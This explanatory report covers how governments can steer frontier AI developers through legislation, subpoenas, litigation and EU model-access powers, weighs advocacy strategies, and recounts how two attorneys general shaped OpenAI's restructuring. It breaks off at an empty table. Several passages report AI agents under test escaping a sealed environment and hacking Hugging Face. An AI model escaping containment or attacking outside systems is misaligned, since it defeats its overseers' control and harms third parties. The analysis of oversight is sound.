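# How democratic governments can steer frontier AI developers through existing institutions

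## What democratic steering means and which institutions can do it

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Legislatures, courts, attorneys general and regulators hold general powers over business, although most are much older than these companies and none was set up to direct AI research. Between them, they can pass laws, demand documents, sue, withhold contracts and refuse permits. Using these powers changes what AI companies do in some cases but not in others.

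Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The main American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Mistral AI in France and DeepSeek in China are among the best known elsewhere. A California statute, SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and it has heavier duties. Computing power is a rough measure of capability and may become less accurate over time, so the statute requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

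Several events made the conduct of frontier AI developers a public question in 2026. In April Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to some 50 vetted partners. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) allows in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that this may have been the responsible course, but a single firm made the decision without public deliberation. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Industry insiders warned that the technology was moving too fast and threatened human society. In November California sued OpenAI, while the state's own finances relied on the industry. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, put AI-related venture capital in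 California that year at $366 billion, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What counts as steering

Democratic steering means that an elected body, or an office answerable to one, changes a developer's conduct through its lawful powers. A fine does not count as steering if the company pays it and carries on as before. An unelected office can steer if it answers to an elected body, as the European Commission does to the European Parliament, which approves its appointment and can vote it out. A minister who gets his way by a private threat with no legal power behind it has influenced the company but not steered it.

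Companies sometimes ask the public what their systems should do, but they don't have to follow the answers, even if the process can look democratic. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to try out ways of collecting public preferences about AI behaviour, under the title "Democratic Inputs to AI". Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had a representative sample of Americans supply rules for a chatbot. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, objects that the OpenAI exercise was purely advisory and that the Anthropic rules informed only part of the model's training. It also says the rules lack substance (one reads "AI should be more convenient") and blames poor briefing of the participants. Better briefing would improve the advice but would not oblige the company to take it.

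Governments can direct developers without democratic authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews models before they reach the public, belongs to a government that was not freely elected. Stanger compares this review to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that the National Security Agency designates through a classified process. The comparison goes too far, since American presidents are elected and Congress can override an executive order by statute. But it has some force, because voters cannot judge the designation process while it is classified.

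Steering is hardest to distinguish from a company changing course for its own reasons. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after the July attack, before California sued. Its spokesman cited those steps when the Associated Press asked for a response to the suit (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The attack alone may have prompted the changes, but companies also act early when they expect a lawsuit or a new law, and it is hard to tell from outside which motive led to a change.

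### The powers available

The table shows who holds each power and what the holder can force a company to do.

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Congress; state legislatures | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Parliament | New duties, with penalties for breach |
| Investigation and subpoena | Congressional committees; attorneys general; federal agencies | Commission, through its AI Office | Statutory inquiries; regulators; select committees (weakly) | Documents and testimony; in the EU, access to models |
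| Litigation under general law | State attorneys general; federal agencies | Mainly national authorities, in national courts | Regulators for competition, consumer and data protection | Changed practices, penalties, repayment of profits |
| Licensing and market access | No general licence for frontier models | Commission | No general licence for frontier models | In the EU, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
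| Procurement | Federal departments; states; Congress through the budget | Member states; EU institutions | Departments and other public bodies | Contract terms, if the company wants the contract |
| Permits | Mostly state and local authorities | Member states and their local authorities | Local planning authorities; ministers in some cases | Conditions on data centres and power plants, or no building at all |
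| Public hearings | Congressional and state committees | Committees of the European Parliament | Select committees | By itself, nothing |

Legislation reaches furthest because a legislature can create new duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But Congress can override state laws with a federal rule (pre-emption), and companies can challenge them in court. In December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block another California law, on the disclosure of training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law an unconstitutional regime that destroys trade secrets.

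The three jurisdictions differ most in how they investigate. The US Congress has a "power of inquiry", which Garvey (2021), in *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities*, traced to its need for information when it oversees existing laws and considers new ones. Committees exercise it by subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, and anyone who refuses risks a citation for contempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* lists three formal methods of enforcement. Congress can refer the refusal for prosecution, ask a court to order compliance, or detain the witness itself, which it has not done since the 1930s. In practice, enforcement therefore depends on prosecutors and judges. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, most of whom are elected, can also investigate. A coalition of them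 demanded information from OpenAI in August 2026, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The European Commission can act against providers of general-purpose models without first going to court. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from them, obtain access to their models for evaluation, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Access can extend to source code. In the spring, before these powers began, the Commission depended on Anthropic's consent for access to Mythos, a model the company held back in April. The Commission's spokesman could promise only that it would "ensure to receive, if needed," access once the powers began, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,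 reported. The Commission has since sent requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital, which describes this as the first reported use of the new powers.

British select committees may "send for persons, papers and records", but White, writing for the Institute for Government, notes that they can compel only witnesses within the UK. This limits their power over companies whose leaders live in California. The sanction for refusing is also weak within the UK. Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the EU, refused to give evidence to a committee in 2018 and 2019. The House of Commons formally admonished him, but less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser. The lawyers Jones and Ludlam, in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, contrast this with a statutory inquiry, where refusal without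 reasonable excuse is a crime and a court can enforce a summons by arrest. But an inquiry cannot compel witnesses abroad either. The inquiry into the Post Office's faulty accounting software could not compel the company's former top lawyer to testify because she lived in Australia.

Governments can sue AI developers under general law, meaning law not written for AI, without waiting for new legislation. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI on consumer-protection and common-law grounds, and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In such cases, the state must prove its case and fit the training of AI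 models into legal categories developed for other things. If it succeeds, a judge can order the company to change how it works.

Only the EU has a power designed specifically to take general-purpose models off the market. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also make binding any commitments the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed something comparable for the United States, a standards body whose tests a model would eventually have to pass before release there.

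Governments can use procurement and permits to influence a company, but not to control it. A government department can write conditions into a contract, such as the $200 million one that OpenAI signed with the US Department of Defense, but the company can turn the contract down. A county can delay a developer's expansion by refusing a permit for a data centre, but it has no say over what the developer trains elsewhere. Hearings put pressure on companies only through publicity, which is sometimes enough. In January 2025 a representative of Shein, the online fashion retailer, avoided a Commons committee's questions about labour in its supply chain, and the chairman said that the committee was "pretty horrified". Jones and Ludlam advise companies to cooperate with committees because the damage to their reputation can easily exceed any legal penalty.

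### Four questions to ask of every case

1. Which power did officials use, or credibly threaten to use?
2. Who pressed from outside, whether campaigners, voters, employees or rival companies?
3. What did the developer do that it would not otherwise have done?
4. Who had the ability to check that it did so?

A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. After a campaign group lobbies for two years, a state legislature passes a law in spring that requires developers to publish a safety policy by 1 January. On 1 December, a company called Halden AI publishes a safety policy that does not mention the law.

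The power is legislation, and the outside pressure came from the campaign group. The third question, whether the law caused Halden to adopt the policy, is much harder. Halden may have written the policy to comply, or it may have drafted it before the bill because its business customers wanted one. The publication date is consistent with both explanations. Dated drafts would help to decide between them, as would the behaviour of similar companies that the law doesn't cover. If those companies published such policies in the same months, the law probably did little to bring about Halden's. If Halden's text follows the statute heading by heading, the law at least shaped the contents. Even if the law changed nothing in December, it may still stop Halden from dropping the policy later without a penalty.

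Suppose the state office in charge of checking compliance employs lawyers but no engineers and has no access to Halden's models. It can confirm that the policy exists, but it must take Halden's word that the company follows it.

The example resembles a real case. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the law with the existence of those frameworks. Its effect, if it has one, should appear in what the frameworks contain, in how the companies that lagged behind now act, and in how carefully companies describe their frameworks now that the law forbids materially false statements about them.

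An office may also be able to check and still not do so. One reason is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, for instance because its officials hope to work there. Another is structural power, the influence a company has over government, even without lobbying, because the public depends on its investment or services. In California, for example, AI investment helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, and officials know this without OpenAI having to tell them. California sued anyway, so this kind of dependence does not determine what a government will do.

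### Where the disagreement starts

Some argue that existing institutions suffice if officials use them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, quoted by the Odyssean Institute, considers more public participation in AI costly and misdirected, and would rather make ordinary administration more democratic. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, is encouraged by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law first applying to the largest platforms. The early cases brought no fines in the first year, but Christoph says that platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously, though he offers no measure of that change. He also concedes that the team enforcing the law was larger and more experienced than the AI Office, for which one report recommended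 at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Others think these institutions are too slow or too weak. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that regulation often arrives after developers have made the design choices that matter, when the effects are hard to undo. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that citizens should share decision-making authority because everyone will feel the technology's effects. Stanger wants a federation of libraries and other civic bodies to run their own AI systems, and estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. She rejects the Hassabis plan because it is modeled on Wall Street's industry-funded self-regulator. She notes that Facebook created an Oversight Board for its content decisions, and that Mark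 Zuckerberg then rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it. However, a new body also needs legal authority, staff and access to models. A library federation could offer people an alternative to the big developers, but it could not compel those developers to do anything unless an existing legislature gave it that power.

A third camp sees government direction itself as the greater danger. Officials who can decide what a model may do could use that power to watch citizens, reward allies or shut out competitors. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a future in which power is widely distributed would be safer. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but people with no stake in the company share the worry. The Harvard chapter reports the fear that rules designed for large firms will drive out the hobbyists and small teams who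 work on openly shared models. Stanger, a critic of the big developers, calls a secret rulebook held by a security agency centralisation "in near-pure form". Supporters of public direction usually reply that without it, the same decisions fall to a handful of executives whom voters cannot remove. How well that answers the fear depends on whether courts and legislatures can restrain the officials who give the orders.

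## Strategies proposed for combining institutional and outside pressure

Officials often hold powers over AI companies that they do not use. People who want them to act can follow an inside strategy, working through officials, experts, legislation and litigation. They can also put outside pressure on officials or the companies through protest, campaigning, voting, strikes, employee action or publicity. Almost all proposals combine the two, but they differ on which should lead and whether a loud outside campaign undermines the inside work.

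### The dispute among AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates worry that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill many people. For most of the past decade they pursued the inside strategy, taking jobs at the AI companies, in government and at think tanks. They reasoned that the subject is technical and changes quickly, so useful proposals must come from people who follow it closely. They also thought that because few officials make the decisions, persuading them is easier than persuading a country.

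*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, lists several results of this approach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought in some transparency, and the EU's AI Act includes testing and transparency duties. Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from the leading companies to evaluate models. Within the companies, safety researchers won a significant amount of computing power for their own work.

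Insiders can undo policies that other insiders won. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* criticizes EU lawmakers for delaying and slimming down key provisions of the AI Act. Industry also works from the inside, and with more money. Trump could rescind the order alone, whereas changing the AI Act took a majority in the European Parliament, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026. Inside victories seem to last longer when legislators write them into statute, which usually takes more public support than an executive order does.

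Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, thinks a mass movement could supply that support. Its *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes most existing advocacy as slow and "disconnected from broader public energy". It argues that people want more caution than they are getting, and that social movements suit a technology that changes fast and touches many parts of life. There is some evidence for the first claim. In a recent Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72 per cent of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. But people who would welcome such laws may not vote on the issue.

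Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), an article from the same group, lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political opening. In June 2025 the AI safety movement had few of them. People were enjoying their chatbots, and no event had yet helped the movement as Chernobyl helped the campaign against nuclear power. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 may be such a trigger, so the months after it are a fair test of the theory.

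The article's precedents are mixed. Google employees got the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare. The Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 won terms on AI in their contract with film studios, but that contract does not bind AI developers. The article also says that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, became a rallying point that forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, and police did not arrest Williams until January 2020.

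In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would do more harm than good. People join a movement for a simple demand and judge its leaders by whether they stick to it. The campaign for Britain to leave the EU could unite very different voters because it had one fixed goal, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would by now be defending something unworkable. Its supporters also could not tell whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Leicht expects an AI safety movement to drift towards causes its members already care about, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of big technology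 firms. Politicians could then satisfy it with regulation that does little for safety.

Leicht also fears that funder-built campaigns could discredit the public support that already exists. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht thinks senators did so because they believed that the popular opposition voiced by the activist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn was genuine. If funders had assembled that opposition in advance, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Some campaigners do pay to reach an audience. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such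 as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. In reply to a critic, he said that he values democratic engagement with AI and objects only to people building it strategically.

If popular opposition sank the moratorium, as this argument accepts, then outside pressure worked, and the only dispute is whether anyone should organise it. Rogers told Transformer that many technical people underrate the public's grasp of complex subjects. She pointed to the climate movement, where groups with very different tactics share the goal of limiting warming, though she was unsure whether AI campaigners could agree on a shared goal. Hollywood writers, the neighbours of a data centre and researchers who fear extinction do not obviously want the same thing. They could perhaps agree to demand an institution, and that demand would stay relevant for longer than one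 for a particular limit. For example, a movement could campaign for a yearly review like the one in California's SB 53 without knowing what numbers the review would produce.

Research on which messages mobilise people partly supports Leicht. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children mobilised people most, and existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group. Leicht would see this as a sign that other causes will capture the effort. The centre proposes using these everyday worries to recruit people, on the theory that they will create demand for structural measures. The test could not measure which laws people would settle for once mobilised.

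The two sides would have to cooperate first on data centres. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* counters that correcting people on such points does more harm than good, because it sounds condescending and ignores their broader complaint that the companies care nothing for the places where they build. Some cooperation has happened anyway. A London protest on AI had the support of Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against data centres the same weekend. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the protesters who were asked about that week's row between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not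 been following it, so the protest had attracted people well beyond specialists.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Leicht also expects the public to judge careful policy groups by the protesters it sees in the news. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's militants on its moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published experiments in 2022 in which people read about movements with a moderate faction and a radical one. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. A survey study of Just Stop Oil, which disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022, linked awareness of the protests to more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Ostarek and Rogers co-wrote that study and also advocate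 the strategy it favours, though this does not make it wrong.

Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, is a less clear case. The public disliked its tactics, which the group itself said had failed. Social Change Lab still credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

Violent protest has a worse record than peaceful protest. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in 2020 that violent protests in 1968 pushed white voters towards Richard Nixon, whereas non-violent civil rights protests had helped the Democrats. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI, a group that forbids its members to break the law, condemned violence. Few people outside the field could tell the two groups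 apart by name, and Leicht notes that moderates gain from radicals only while the public clearly distinguishes them. Disruptive but peaceful protest therefore probably helps policy groups that stay visibly separate from it. AI safety groups may find this separation difficult if they share donors as well as a label.

### Tripartism

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, considered how a regulator should deal with the same firm over many years. In the article *Tripartism* (1991) and the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argued that regulation works best when the two sides cooperate, because the firm then admits problems early and the regulator does not waste effort on trivial breaches. But the closeness that allows cooperation also allows the firm to capture the regulator. They therefore proposed giving a public interest group, such as a union or a consumer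 association, access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator has.

A game with invented numbers shows why this might work. Each year the firm either complies or evades. The officials either cooperate by taking its word on small matters or police it strictly. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the officials' second.

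| | Officials cooperate | Officials police strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm evades** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two sides met only once, each would do better by being hostile whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. But they meet every year. Suppose each side cooperates until the other is hostile, and then never cooperates again. A side that turns hostile earns 5 once and then 1 a year, while a side that keeps cooperating earns 3 every year. Each side does at least as well by cooperating if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

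In capture, the firm evades and the officials keep cooperating in return for a favour, such as the prospect of a well-paid job. Suppose the favour lowers the firm's payoff by 1 and raises the officials' by 4. The firm gets 5 − 1 = 4, and the officials get 0 + 4 = 4. Both get more than the 3 they each got from honest cooperation, so neither wants to stop. The public is worse off but has no say in the arrangement.

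Now suppose a public interest group can read the regulator's files and sues if it discovers the bargain. The firm then loses 4 in penalties and the officials lose 4 in disgrace. If this happens with probability *p*, each side can expect 4 − 4*p* from capture, which is less than 3 once *p* is above one quarter, so the group need not catch every case. The firm cannot keep the officials in the bargain by offering a larger favour, because that would come out of its own share, which is already below 3.

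An overzealous group can undermine the arrangement. If it sues a compliant firm with probability *q*, compliance is worth 3 − 4*q* to the firm. When *q* is 1/2, a compliant firm does no better than one openly fighting its regulator. Capture is unattractive to the firm only if 4 − 4*p* is less than 3 − 4*q*, which means that *p* must exceed *q* by more than 1/4. The group therefore has to be good at telling guilty firms from innocent ones, not just eager to sue.

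The firm might also buy off the group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, so that a rival can replace a group that has become too lenient and the firm would have to buy off each successor too.

Few writers have applied tripartism to frontier developers, and it fits them awkwardly. The probability *p* depends on skill, and a group with lawyers but no engineers could not understand the files. Some of the files might describe how to attack a power grid or how a company guards its models, so sharing them would be dangerous. Existing law mostly keeps such groups out. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and lets only the attorney general sue for its penalties. Proposals for licensed private regulators would add a third party, but the developers would be its customers.

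### Reforms that leave the public stronger

Ayres and Braithwaite treat the state as a neutral regulator that firms might corrupt. Two socialist writers doubted that it had ever been neutral. The first, the French philosopher André Gorz, wanted an alternative to the left's old choice between waiting for a revolution and settling for small improvements. His *Strategy for Labor* (1964) distinguishes reformist reforms, which ask only for what the existing system can accommodate, from non-reformist reforms, which start from what people need and shift power towards them, making their next demand easier to win. A strike for higher pay may leave management as strong as before, but workers who win a say over the speed of the assembly line can use it again the following year.

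By this test, a fine on an AI company is like the pay rise. Giving public inspectors the right to examine how a company trains its models, and funding their hiring and training, is closer to control of the line because it increases what the state knows. Jacobin's *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability* goes further and treats ownership of the systems as decisive.

Nobody can be sure in advance which kind a reform will be. Police body cameras came in as a check on American officers, but critics now complain that they strengthened the police. Inspection of AI models could likewise give the companies an official seal of approval and little else. A follower of Gorz would reply that the people who fought for a reform must keep control of how officials carry it out. Most campaigns disband after they win, so these people would have to stay organised.

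The second writer, Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek political theorist who worked in Paris, applied similar reasoning to the state itself in *State, Power, Socialism* (1978). He saw the state as the condensed result of struggles between social classes, rather than simply a tool of business. These struggles run through ministries, courts and parliaments, so a labour inspectorate and a finance ministry in the same government may pursue opposing aims. He concluded that a movement should struggle within the state to strengthen the offices on its side, while building independent organisations outside it. Without allies inside the state, a movement can obstruct but not govern, and those allies need the movement's support to counter pressure from business.

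The standard objection is that the state absorbs the movements that enter it, because their leaders take on salaries and deadlines and find reasons to be patient. Syriza, a Greek party whose leading figures included admirers of Poulantzas, took office in January 2015 promising to end austerity. In July it accepted its creditors' terms, eight days after voters had rejected similar ones in a referendum. Poulantzas knew of this danger and relied on organisations outside the state to prevent it, which only works if they stay independent once their allies are in power. AI safety advocates seldom cite him, but they have the same disagreement about whether to work at AI companies. Critics of those jobs speak of "safetywashing", meaning that the researchers' presence makes the companies look careful while they keep building more powerful models.

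The American law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs think the law should help independent organisations get the money and protection they need. *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021) proposes offsetting the political influence of wealth by helping other groups organise. Andrias and Sachs prefer this to the usual remedy of limiting political spending, because the Supreme Court has struck down many such limits and because limiting the rich does not organise anyone else. Their model is labour law, which forbids employers to dismiss workers for organising and obliges them to bargain with a union the workers have chosen. They would give tenants, debtors and recipients of public benefits comparable rights: a steady source of funds, places to meet, protection from retaliation, and rights to bargain and to disrupt, for instance by a rent strike.

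The scheme looks circular, since a group too weak to win lower rents also seems too weak to win a law that would strengthen it. The National Labor Relations Act is a partial counterexample. Congress passed it in 1935, when unions were weak but strikes were spreading and many legislators wanted industrial peace. Cities and states can also act when Congress will not. Almost nobody has worked out how to apply the idea to AI, although governments could do so with ordinary powers. For example, a county could require a data centre's developer to negotiate with a residents' association before receiving a permit, and give the association the right to see the power and water figures. SB 53 applies a small part of the idea by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks.

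### Pressure from employees

In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that governments have little reason to restrain powerful companies because they depend on them in their rivalry with other states. Reis concludes that regulation alone will not be enough, and that the engineers and researchers who build AI systems should help change what their companies do. The strategy relies on the pressure AI researchers can put on their employers, who need them and cannot easily replace them because they are scarce.

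Protests by tech workers have had uneven results. When Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon continued it with other contractors. Google and Amazon employees published an anonymous letter against a contract with Israel, but the contract went ahead, and in April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against it. Reis concedes that workers at the big companies now seem to resist military work less than they did.

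*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) addresses people who joined AI companies to make the technology safer. Many of them privately think the race between the companies is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The essay urges them to say so in public. They might lose their jobs or their influence inside the company, but influence that depends on silence doesn't help legislators, who need to hear what the staff think.

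In July 2026 employees applied pressure through a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its title points to the speed of development, which matters far more to an AI company's business than a single military contract. A letter does not bind an employer, but it has force if staff are prepared to stop work or leave, or if officials take it up. When a company tells a legislative committee that it cannot slow down, the committee can call employees who disagree. Testifying would be risky for them, because American labour law protects workers who act together over their own pay and conditions, but its protection is less certain when they protest about what a product may do to other people.

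If a company gives in to its staff and no public body is involved, outside pressure has worked, but the company has not been steered democratically. The same would have been true if Google DeepMind had done what Michael Trazzi wanted when he spent a week on hunger strike outside its London offices.

### Using accidents and layoffs to win a ban

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne go beyond steering and consider how governments might come to ban research into more powerful AI. A ban needs wide agreement that the danger is real, and people are unlikely to agree until they have seen an accident cause some harm. Safety work that prevents small accidents may therefore make a ban less likely and so increase the risk of a far larger disaster. The philosophers recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident to bring about a ban when one occurs.

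Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, reply that they doubt it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm now for a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. A company can explain a small accident as a glitch and promise to fix it, and after a very large one it may be too late to act. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, in which case there would be no warning.

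Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment to build pressure for a ban. If AI destroys jobs quickly, workers in many countries will be angry at the same time, and unions can turn that anger into a demand for a ban. The argument depends on speed, because if the losses come slowly, governments can ease discontent with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that this might mean favouring faster automation in the short run and opposing measures that would reduce the harm to workers, such as a universal basic income. One part of the safety community would speed up automation while another organised the workers it harmed. They admit that the plan might backfire if the public found out.

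Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed to cause accidents, or even to allow them in the morally relevant sense. They know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in an industry. The Luddites opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England and failed. But New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law inspired by fears of automation. Unrest in one country would not constrain others, so a European ban might give the lead to the United States or China. Rapid automation could also make AI harder to remove, because economies would come to depend on it.

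Accident leveraging is much easier to reconcile with democracy than the other plan. Campaigners can prepare for an accident openly and put their case to voters when one happens. A movement that secretly helped put people out of work in order to recruit them would be deceiving the public it claimed to act for. California responded to the Hugging Face attack, a medium-sized accident, by suing one company.

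### What the strategies predict

Several of these strategies could explain the same success. If a bill passes after a year of expert lobbying and street protest, both camps will say their approach worked. The strategies are easiest to tell apart in cases where one kind of pressure was missing, or where officials gave way and the company later tried to go back on its concession.

| Strategy | What it predicts | What would count against it |
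|---|---|---|
| Inside strategy | Officials act where they have expert help, even if few voters are paying attention | Well-drafted measures fail, or do not survive a change of government, for want of public support |
| Mass movement | Officials go further after visible public mobilisation, especially after a trigger event | Large protests leave official decisions as they were |
| Narrow groups (Leicht) | Groups with one constituency and one demand win precise rules; broad campaigns win vague ones | A broad coalition wins a precise safety rule and defends it |
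| Radical flank | Moderate groups gain access when peaceful militants are active and clearly separate | Officials shut out moderates because of what militants did |
| Tripartism | Concessions hold where outsiders can see the evidence and go to court | Outsiders with both rights change nothing, or a regulator without them stays firm |
| Non-reformist reforms (Gorz) | Measures that give the public new knowledge or control make later ones easier to win | Companies turn the new powers to their own use |
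| Struggle inside and outside the state (Poulantzas) | Sympathetic officials achieve more while an independent movement presses them | Officials achieve as much alone, or the movement falls silent once its allies take office |
| Organising through law (Andrias and Sachs) | Groups with legal rights to organise and bargain outlast a single campaign | Groups with such rights stay weak, or those without them do as well |
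| Employee pressure | Companies change course when scarce staff threaten to leave | Companies replace the staff, or rivals take over the work |
| Accident leveraging | A serious accident leads to limits on research itself | Officials treat each accident as one company's fault |

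## How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which gave two state attorneys general a power over it that they lack over Google or Anthropic. An ordinary company's shareholders can sue directors who betray their interests. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too many or too scattered to go to court, so American states have their attorneys general act for them. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as "all of humanity".

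Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had a separate claim to jurisdiction. OpenAI operates from San Francisco, and a state statute makes his office responsible for supervising out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. Other developers profess aims similar to OpenAI's. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and a comparable one from Google DeepMind. But these companies made their promises as businesses, and charity law does not apply to them.

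### From the first plan to the agreements

By 2018 OpenAI's directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. In 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial $1 billion investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, and profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board could hire and fire the managers. It removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then reinstated him after almost all the staff supported him.

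In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end this control. The subsidiary would run all of OpenAI's operations and become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep some shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general supervised the business only through the nonprofit that controlled it, so the plan would also have ended most of their power over the business.

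Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan came out. Bonta said his own investigation had lasted a year and a half (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It then had to agree with the two offices on what control would mean. OpenAI and Bonta's office agreed to a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October. The next day Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

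The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaign's organisers include a former OpenAI employee, a group of lawyers, and the youth organisation Encode.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
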